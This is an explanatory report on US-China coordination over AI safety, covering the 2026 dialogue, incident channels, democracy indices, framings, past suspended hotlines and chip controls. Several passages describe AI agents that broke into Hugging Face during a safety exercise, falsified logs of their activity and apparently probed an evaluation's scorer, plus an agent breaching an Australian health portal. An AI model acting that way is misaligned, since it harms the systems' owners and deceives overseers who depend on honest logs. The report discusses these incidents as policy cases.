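# Government coordination with authoritarian states on AI safety, and the effect of democratic and authoritarian labels

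## The states, the shared risks and the terms

Governments coordinate on AI safety when they adjust their policies on AI risks in response to one another. This coordination can range from occasional talks to binding limits. It is ordinary diplomacy among allies, but it is less clear why the United States and China would work together on safety when each rejects the other's political system and is trying to beat the other at the same technology.

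The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York on 10 November that the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech he described a new dialogue that would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Neither of these modest aims requires either country to approve of how the other governs itself. An accident in one country can hurt people in the other, which is reason enough to cooperate. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security to prevent unintended detonations.

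That precedent suggests that cooperation between rivals is possible, but not that it is likely. A lock that prevents accidental detonation does not make a warhead more powerful, whereas knowledge of how to make an AI system reliable may well make the system more useful, so sharing it could help a rival. American willingness to talk may also depend on being ahead. In May 2026, The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Bessent did not think there would be AI discussions with China if China were leading. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks.

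### Four risks that cross borders

The clearest recent cases are accidents in which people lost control of a system. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that use an AI model to do long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs of their activity. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA also reported. The Australian case matters more for diplomacy because the developer and the victim were in different countries.

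People can misuse AI without any government's involvement. A gang that uses an AI model to find flaws in banking software endangers Shanghai as much as New York. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), Bessent said before the September 2026 summit that the two sides had discussed cyberattacks by non-state actors and AI agents that escape human control. His department was already working with the 11 largest American banks to patch vulnerabilities as more capable models arrived.

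Military escalation is the risk that leaves governments the least time to think. If an AI agent that no officer had launched got into a network carrying nuclear warning data, the government that runs the network would see an intrusion and have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether an attack had begun. Melanie Sisson, who studies security and technology at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that news of an incident in nuclear command-and-control systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

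Another shared risk is that unsafe models can spread. A trained model is a set of files. If a laboratory offers one for download and testers discover a month later that it gives real help to someone making a pathogen, the laboratory can remove the files from its own site but can't recall the copies. Other developers can also reproduce some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs, and the second model may lack the original safeguards. A weak rule in one country can therefore become a problem for all the others.

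Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behavior during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. That division is sensible when the cause is known, but a victim at first knows only that someone or something has broken in. Much of the case for talking to a rival rests on this uncertainty, since the country where the agent came from may be able to explain the break-in.

All four risks concern many states, but the United States and China matter far more than the rest. They lead in AI investment, research, development and deployment, and Siddiqui and colleagues credit them together with most of the world's progress in the field. An agreement between just these two would cover most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), while leaving out either one would exclude a large part of it.

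### From talks to binding limits

Talks commit a government to less than any other form of coordination. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, although older writing reserves the word for AI far beyond human ability. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

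Parallel domestic rules go a step further. Each government regulates its own companies along similar lines but makes no promises to the other. If both required laboratories to test their most capable models before release, for instance, people in each country would gain some protection from the other's mistakes, and neither government would have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. But either side can repeal its rule or quietly stop enforcing it.

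An incident channel is an agreed line of communication for one government to warn another of a serious AI event. Setting up the line is the easy part. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on a warning it never received. The two then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

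Experts disagree about which incidents would trigger use of the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. The Hugging Face break-in would have led to a call to Beijing under Triolo's trigger, but might not have under Chan's. As Arab48 noted, the White House document from the September summit did not name the agencies that would run the channel or the kinds of incident that would call for its use.

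Shared testing requires still more of the two sides, which must examine models by common methods and let each other see at least some of the results. Bessent announced in November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Such an exchange falls short of shared testing because a country can hand over a testing method without sharing any of its own models' results.

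Binding limits would restrict what a state or its companies may build or deploy. They need verification (checking compliance without relying on a party's word) more than any other form of coordination does. Washington and Beijing have no binding limits on frontier AI. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the present relationship allows.

Everything from the dialogue to a treaty falls under official talks between governments. Track II talks bring together people who have no authority to commit a government, such as scientists and retired statesmen. Siddiqui and colleagues count Henry Kissinger's 2023 discussions with Xi as Track II, along with the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from both countries. One of those meetings produced the Beijing Statement, which set out "red lines" for AI systems,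 including autonomous replication (a system copying itself without human help) and the deception of regulators. The statement is much more specific than anything in Bessent's description of the official dialogue, but it is not binding. A headline about Chinese and American "agreement" on AI may refer to either official or Track II talks.

### Which states count as authoritarian

An authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Applying that definition requires judging whether elections are free and fair, and most of those judgments come from two published indices.

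The first comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Its staff ask researchers who know a country well to score several hundred indicators, such as government censorship of the media or violence at elections. Typically five or more experts rate each indicator. The project combines their ratings into indices from 0 to 1 and publishes an uncertainty range for each score.

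*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to sort countries into four classes. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but with too little fairness or freedom of expression and association for the vote to count as democratic. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

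*Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), by the American organization Freedom House, uses a simpler method. Freedom House gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. It then weights the two totals equally to rate the country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Pew Research Center's review of recent ratings of American democracy adds a third index, from the Economist Intelligence Unit, which also covers political participation and political culture. The scores for individual states below come from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

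| State | Class at the end of 2025, from Nord and colleagues | Score out of 100 and status, from Freedom House |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy | 81, Free |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free |
| China | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
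| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |

On China there is nothing to argue about. The trouble starts higher up the table.

Nord and colleagues put India, Singapore and Russia in the same class of autocracy, but Freedom House scores India 50 points above Russia. Freedom House moved India from Free to Partly Free in 2020, and India's score has fallen from 76 to 62 over two decades, but Partly Free is still far from a classification as an autocracy. Whether the world's most populous country counts as authoritarian therefore depends on the index. The choice of index also affects estimates of how many people live under autocracies. Nord and colleagues put the figure at 74 percent of the world's people, and India accounts for a large part of that.

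Russia and the United Arab Emirates even change places. The Emirates have the higher score and the lower class. The line between the two kinds of autocracy turns on whether multiparty elections for the executive exist at all, and Russia does hold them, however unfair they are. Freedom House gives more room to civil liberties, where the Emirates get 13 points and Russia 8. (Washington treats the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as partners in AI all the same, so regime type alone does not settle whom it works with.)

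In 2025 the United States dropped out of V-Dem's class of liberal democracies for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem lowered its score on the Liberal Democracy Index from 0.75 to 0.57, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62, which left it 51st of 179 countries. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger one-year fall. Freedom House lowered its own score for the country by 3 points, to 81, compared with 93 in 2005, but still rates it Free.

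The change of class calls for some caution. Nord and colleagues mark the United States as a borderline case that could still be a liberal democracy, and the project's Steering Committee endorses the scores but has not endorsed the four-class typology. The experts also rate election-specific indicators only in election years, so the American figures for 2025 still reflect the 2024 vote. Even with the change of class, the United States is not comparable to China on either index. But a coalition of "liberal democracies", if defined strictly by this classification, would for now exclude the country most likely to lead it.

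### One escaped agent in three framings

Framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes one description of the problem and the remedy it suggests. Two people can agree on the facts of an event and still frame it differently. For example, they could agree that an AI agent escaped its developer's test environment, broke into a company's servers in another country and deleted the records of its break-in, but describe the problem differently and so favor different remedies.

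Regime framing describes AI policy as a contest between democracies and autocracies, so someone using it would first ask whose agent escaped. If the agent came from a Chinese laboratory, they would say the escape was to be expected in a country with no free press or independent court to expose faults. If it came from an American laboratory, they would emphasize that the public found out. In either case, their remedy would be for democracies to set the rules together and keep powerful AI from autocracies.

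Race framing describes AI development as a contest with a winner, regardless of the contestants' regimes. Under this framing, the escape is mainly a setback, or even a sign of how capable the agent has become. The framing implies that the developer should fix the fault quickly and tell the rival as little as possible, and that a long pause would be worse than the break-in because the rival would use the time to catch up.

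A shared-risk framing presents accidents and misuse as dangers to all states, so the laboratory's nationality hardly matters. The next agent could come from either country and end up in either. The remedy is to warn the other government, explain what failed and compare safeguards.

Officials switch between these framings. In May 2026, The Daily Signal reported Bessent speaking of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" on AI and then rolling them out to the world. In June he said the danger was that China would get ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By November he was talking about shared risks. Xi also used the shared-risk framing when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times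 (2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

Regime framing and race framing are easy to confuse, since the same speakers use both and the rival is usually China. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that China became a democracy. Bessent's June warning about China getting ahead would still make sense, but an argument that AI must be kept from autocracies would no longer apply to China.

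## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2023

The United States and China began high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals, and they approved a diplomatic effort to begin in 2024. As of 2026, the governments have agreed to set up the line but have published no rules for using it. They have agreed on little else about AI.

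### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent a large delegation and had high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly moved the conversation to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and related technology to China. The meeting ended without a joint text.

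Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, attributes this to distrust. He thinks Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative that would limit a capability. That is an American's account of Chinese motives, but the suspicion is easy to understand, because Washington was already restricting China's access to chips when it wanted to discuss the dangers of the AI built with them.

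The first agreement came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Peru. They agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, as *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article on Centrum.cz about later talks between the two countries, recalled. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement too broadly, as an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

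Besides the decision to use nuclear weapons, command and control includes the satellites and radars that watch for a launch, the software that sorts their data, and the links that carry orders. A military could use AI in all of these and still keep the Lima promise, as long as a person gave the final order. Human control would offer little protection if that person was acting on a false AI warning of incoming missiles. The promise also included no way to verify that either side was keeping it.

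Sullivan still valued it as proof that the two countries could do something together on AI. He says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a more hands-off view and did not seem interested.

### The Beijing summit

That changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos. People in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that, before Trump's visit to Beijing, alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency line. A senior official told reporters that the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting to start discussing a channel, whose form was still undecided. But Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, told the newspaper that almost no American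 policymakers supported formal discussions with China on AI governance.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", then lists an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn and the two countries' support for each other as hosts of the G20 and APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The leaders discussed AI and cyber issues only lightly.

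Specialists disagreed sharply about the outcome. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, judged the summit almost unfruitful on science and technology. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a more positive assessment, according to which the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Wang's verdict is fair if the measure is agreed texts. But on 21 July Reuters reported plans for an official AI dialogue, and according to Asia Times (2026), frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection were due to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington.

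The two sides explained the talks differently. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai that July. Bessent had said in May that there would be no talks if China were leading. Each public heard that its own side was negotiating from strength, which probably made the talks easier to defend at home.

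### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Most of the September agreement was in place before Xi arrived. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue with an emergency line, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent told CNBC that he hoped to begin discussing protocols for the main risks.

China counts that weekend as the dialogue's first session. Commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Geneva does not count because it took place outside that mechanism. The same round also covered tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council. A report from the state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams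 hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), also presented the AI talks as part of the trade consultations.

Trade talks are an unusual venue for AI safety, because the finance minister and vice premier who lead them do not run a laboratory, a cyber agency or an army. But both governments want the trade meetings to continue, so AI gets a regular place on the agenda without anyone having to justify a separate negotiation. However, a dispute over tariffs can now delay discussion of escaped AI agents. On the same Sunday, Bessent and He also discussed a trade truce due to expire on 10 November, and Bessent would not say clearly whether they had agreed to extend it.

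Trump and Xi met later that week. On Friday 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House did not release its fact sheet until late that night.

The American text and the Chinese foreign ministry's match almost line for line. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese one.

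| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Bilateral, for SI incidents | Bilateral, for AI incidents |

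The White House said the leaders had agreed to use its term, but the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" when it described the same outcomes. Either the agreement on wording applied only to American documents, or Beijing did not take it very seriously. The mismatch is harmless while both sides treat the terms as synonyms. It would matter if someone later read "SI incident" in the older sense, as an incident involving a system far beyond human ability. No such system broke into Hugging Face, so a government that wanted to avoid an awkward call could then say that nothing reportable had happened.

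Both governments agreed to discuss the benefits of AI as well as its safety, so either can use the sessions to ask for commercial or scientific cooperation. Trump did something like this in Shenzhen, where he spoke of expanding cooperation in farm products, energy and AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026).

American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

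Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, took nearly the opposite position, favoring a voice for more countries (玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could move first and build trust while the federal government moved slowly. While the two governments talk, they can postpone the disagreement over who else should take part, but it would return with each step toward common rules.

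In the September texts, both governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. Analysts told CBS that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs but that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen and what they wrote down

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. Bessent made the most ambitious claim about what the meeting achieved on AI. He told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

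He described the agreement in two ways in the same interview, saying at one point that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would prevent a drone from choosing a target without a person, while the second would allow a general to approve an operation on Monday and leave the drones to choose targets for the rest of the week. Centrum.cz pointed out that Washington had not explained whether it meant approval of the whole operation or confirmation of every strike.

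VOA reported that neither version appeared in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did include Xi's point about keeping AI under human control, but Centrum.cz noted that the ministry named no limits on military systems. Trump was even vaguer, telling NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good.

Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly. The Chinese text does not contradict him, because human control over AI in general would include control over weapons. But the text is also consistent with a meeting in which nobody mentioned weapons, so Beijing could later deny that it had accepted any military rule without contradicting anything it had published.

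The missing definitions matter because armies want AI for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with twenty seconds to accept or reject a target is "involved", but can do little more than agree. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

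Bessent's rule is broader than the Lima promise because it covers conventional forces as well as nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly established. Biden and Xi put the Lima promise on the record, while the only source for Bessent's rule so far is one official's television interview.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a "Declaration toward Peace". They reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and endorsed United Nations reform, more production of refined fuels and immunity for state officials. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The Korea Times does not mention AI among the subjects covered, and Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, does not list it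 among the four areas of agreement. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in their separate meeting.

### The November session and the G20

People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems at the dialogue's next session in November. On 21 November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave the session's date as 27 November and described online and in-person preparations covering the agenda and participants.

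Only one newspaper gave that date, and it remains unconfirmed whether officials met then. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri published a commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin (Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*) proposing that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would shift the dialogue from warnings after an accident to duties that might prevent one.

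If the session were delayed, either government could easily avoid admitting it by counting the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the summit itself would advance the dialogue. That would satisfy the September wording, but it would not replace a working session. Even if the two presidents agreed that incidents are worth reporting, officials would still have to decide which ones.

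Trump and Xi are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in mid-December, which Trump is due to host in Florida. It would be their fourth meeting of 2026, according to The Straits Times and The Korea Times. The G20 as a whole is a less promising place for an AI agreement than that meeting because, according to Stan, the United States has asked G20 members not to govern AI.

### How an incident channel would work

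An emergency line has to carry a warning from a company in one country to someone in the other who can act on it. The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test because its dates are known. AI agents attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

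Hugging Face is an American company, so Washington had nothing to explain to Beijing. Washington might have had to explain if the agents had broken into a similar site in China on the same dates.

The warning would have to start at OpenAI, which is why Triolo puts domestic reporting rules first. But a reporting duty would have helped only from 20 July, because OpenAI did not know about the attack before then. For the week between the end of the attack and that date, Chinese investigators would have been studying an organized break-in by hundreds of agents while the US government had no report to pass on. During that week, the Chinese side would have needed to use the channel first, to ask whether an American laboratory had been running a cyber exercise. An American agency could then have asked the laboratories. The two governments have not said whether the channel may be used for questions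 as well as warnings.

Companies also need a reason to report promptly. Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management, not "a bunch of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face incident (translated from Now Finance's Chinese account). He was right to hold the company responsible, since otherwise nobody would be. But managers who expect blame have a motive to keep investigating before they tell anyone. A reporting rule therefore needs a deadline counted from when the company first suspects its own system.

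Once the report reaches Washington, an official must decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Stan reported that before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The country sending the alert would have to judge whether an incident threatened the country receiving it. An American official might regard a break-in at a site for sharing models as an embarrassing crime, while officials in Beijing who saw American AI agents on a Chinese company's servers might suspect espionage. Triolo's suggested trigger, unauthorized access by an AI agent, would require less judgment but produce many more alerts.

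Other incidents are harder to fit under either rule. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund and is quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. A company that lost a valuable model to thieves would probably not want its government to tell a rival about it. Yet the theft could endanger both countries if the thieves removed the model's safeguards.

Yuyuan Tantian wants the two governments to begin with shared classes of risk, including a common idea of what makes a loss of control "serious". One way to do that would be for each side to say whether it would have sent a warning in recent cases, such as Hugging Face and the breach of the Australian health portal. This would take little effort and would reveal any disagreements before an emergency. Experts who spoke to VOA thought that exchanging information about recent incidents would be enough to make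 the November session a success.

Someone must then receive the warning. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but they cannot be on call at all hours to interpret server logs. The technical staff Triolo has in mind could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would need the authority to contact a minister at any hour, or a president if the agents had reached nuclear systems. They would also need to know which channel to use, because an agent in a military network would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, and the governments agreed in September to work on separate communications for each. The governments have not named the contacts for the AI channel.

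In the Hugging Face case, a first message could be brief: American agents entered these servers on 11 July, the company has stopped them, and no official ordered the attack. The last claim is the hardest to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the hotline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it a possible step in the right direction but said it was unclear how either capital would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

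The receiver therefore needs evidence that it can check. Records from the victim's servers would be more useful than a developer's logs, because the agents at Hugging Face had falsified logs of their own activity. OpenAI could describe the traffic that its agents should have produced, and Chinese engineers could compare that description with the traffic they had seen.

The agents' motive would be harder to prove. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An official in Beijing might reasonably see that as a poor excuse. An outside investigator should be more credible than OpenAI, but METR published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. A report on that schedule could still help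 repair trust, but it would come far too late to stop a retaliatory strike.

Yuyuan Tantian also says the rules for these messages should specify how soon a government must notify the other, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so. Washington and Beijing have published none of these details. A penalty for failing to notify would make the messages mandatory rather than voluntary.

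Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Evidence that would reassure the Chinese might also help them attack. A full explanation of how the agents got in would describe a security flaw that other companies might not have fixed yet. The Chinese victim's questions could also reveal what its defenders can detect.

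Sending the information in stages would reduce the danger. The first call could give the time and place of the attack and an assurance that it was an accident. Details for identifying the agents' traffic could follow within hours, and a description of the flaw could follow once engineers had repaired it. Companies would also want to know in advance what their government may pass to the other side. If OpenAI thought its confidential report to Washington would reach its Chinese competitors, it would include as little as the law allowed.

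## How disputes over chips, spying and Taiwan interrupt safety talks

An incident channel does not help when one government will not speak to the other. This has happened several times between Washington and Beijing, often because of a dispute unrelated to the talks it interrupted.

### Suspended talks

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory. China responded on 5 August by cancelling three sets of military talks with the United States and suspending cooperation in five areas: the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, narcotics and climate change (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

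Of the talks China suspended after Pelosi's trip to Taiwan, those on climate change most resemble talks on AI safety. Climate change endangers China too, and the trip had no bearing on it. China could punish Washington by suspending the climate talks because Washington wanted them. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, accused Beijing of opening and closing military channels to show its pleasure or displeasure, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). If China treats other talks the same way, American enthusiasm for an AI dialogue gives China more reason to suspend it.

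Accusations of spying have had a similar effect. In 2014 the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and China suspended its part in a joint working group on cybersecurity (Freeman and McFarland, 2026, *Seatbelts for Speeders*). The two governments lost a forum for discussing hacking during a dispute about it. An American indictment over a stolen AI model could interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way.

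Washington does this too. In February 2023 it cancelled a visit by Secretary of State Antony Blinken after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

Biden and Xi announced in November 2022 that many of the halted dialogues would resume, and Freeman and McFarland find that China often negotiates new lines of communication after a crisis. But three months is a long gap for AI. A three-month suspension that began on the day of the Hugging Face break-in would have lasted past the Washington summit.

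### The unanswered call

The balloon also tested a crisis line. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023, and the Pentagon immediately requested a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. CNN (2023) reported that China declined. According to The Washington Times (2023), the Chinese Defense Ministry said that the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for the two militaries to talk.

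The equipment worked. Austin was using the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries agreed to set up in 2008. One side requests a call or videoconference, and the other has at least 48 hours to respond. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the United States, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When Americans raised anything more sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, but nothing happened afterward.

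Even a reply within 48 hours could come too late in an AI incident. If the three-day attack on Hugging Face had hit a Chinese site and Beijing had taken 48 hours to reply, most of the attack would have been over before the two governments spoke.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for China's reluctance. Experts they cite say that Chinese leaders think a hotline encourages American risk-taking, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. If American commanders can always call to explain themselves, they may be more willing to operate close to China. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, and a quick explanation could waste that chance. The party leadership can take days to settle on a response, and a Chinese official who talks to a foreign government before then risks being accused of foreign influence.

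China has used the link when it was worried enough. In the autumn of 2020, Beijing thought that military action might be imminent and wanted reassurance. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the American election. In 2023, by contrast, the balloon had already been shot down, and China had a grievance to express.

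An AI incident could resemble either case. If Beijing found American AI agents in a network that controls missiles, it would probably take Washington's call because it would urgently want to know whether an attack was coming. If the agents had damaged a hospital's records and then apparently stopped, Beijing might prefer to put off answering. That would be a mistake if other agents were still running and only the American developer knew how to find them.

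A text channel might help with part of this. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a system that would let the receiver acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could then confirm that the warning had arrived without speaking for the party.

### Chip controls and the question of motive

Talks can also take place on schedule but achieve nothing because one side doubts the other's motives for holding them. American chip controls are a major reason China doubts American motives.

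On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy or manufacture certain advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described the chips as used in military applications. The bureau's rule cited China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, the under secretary responsible for the controls, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services, according to Converge Digest. These reasons all concern how China might deliberately use the chips, rather than AI accidents.

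In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip sales to much of the world while exempting certain allies and partners. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries. The American chipmaker Nvidia replied that it would do nothing for US security, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The government never enforced the rule.

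The Trump administration has allowed some chip sales to China. Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own, according to The Straits Times.

Until that month, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. It could sign a contract with a data center in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and get back a trained model without any chip entering China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had once advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026)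 cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7 percent.

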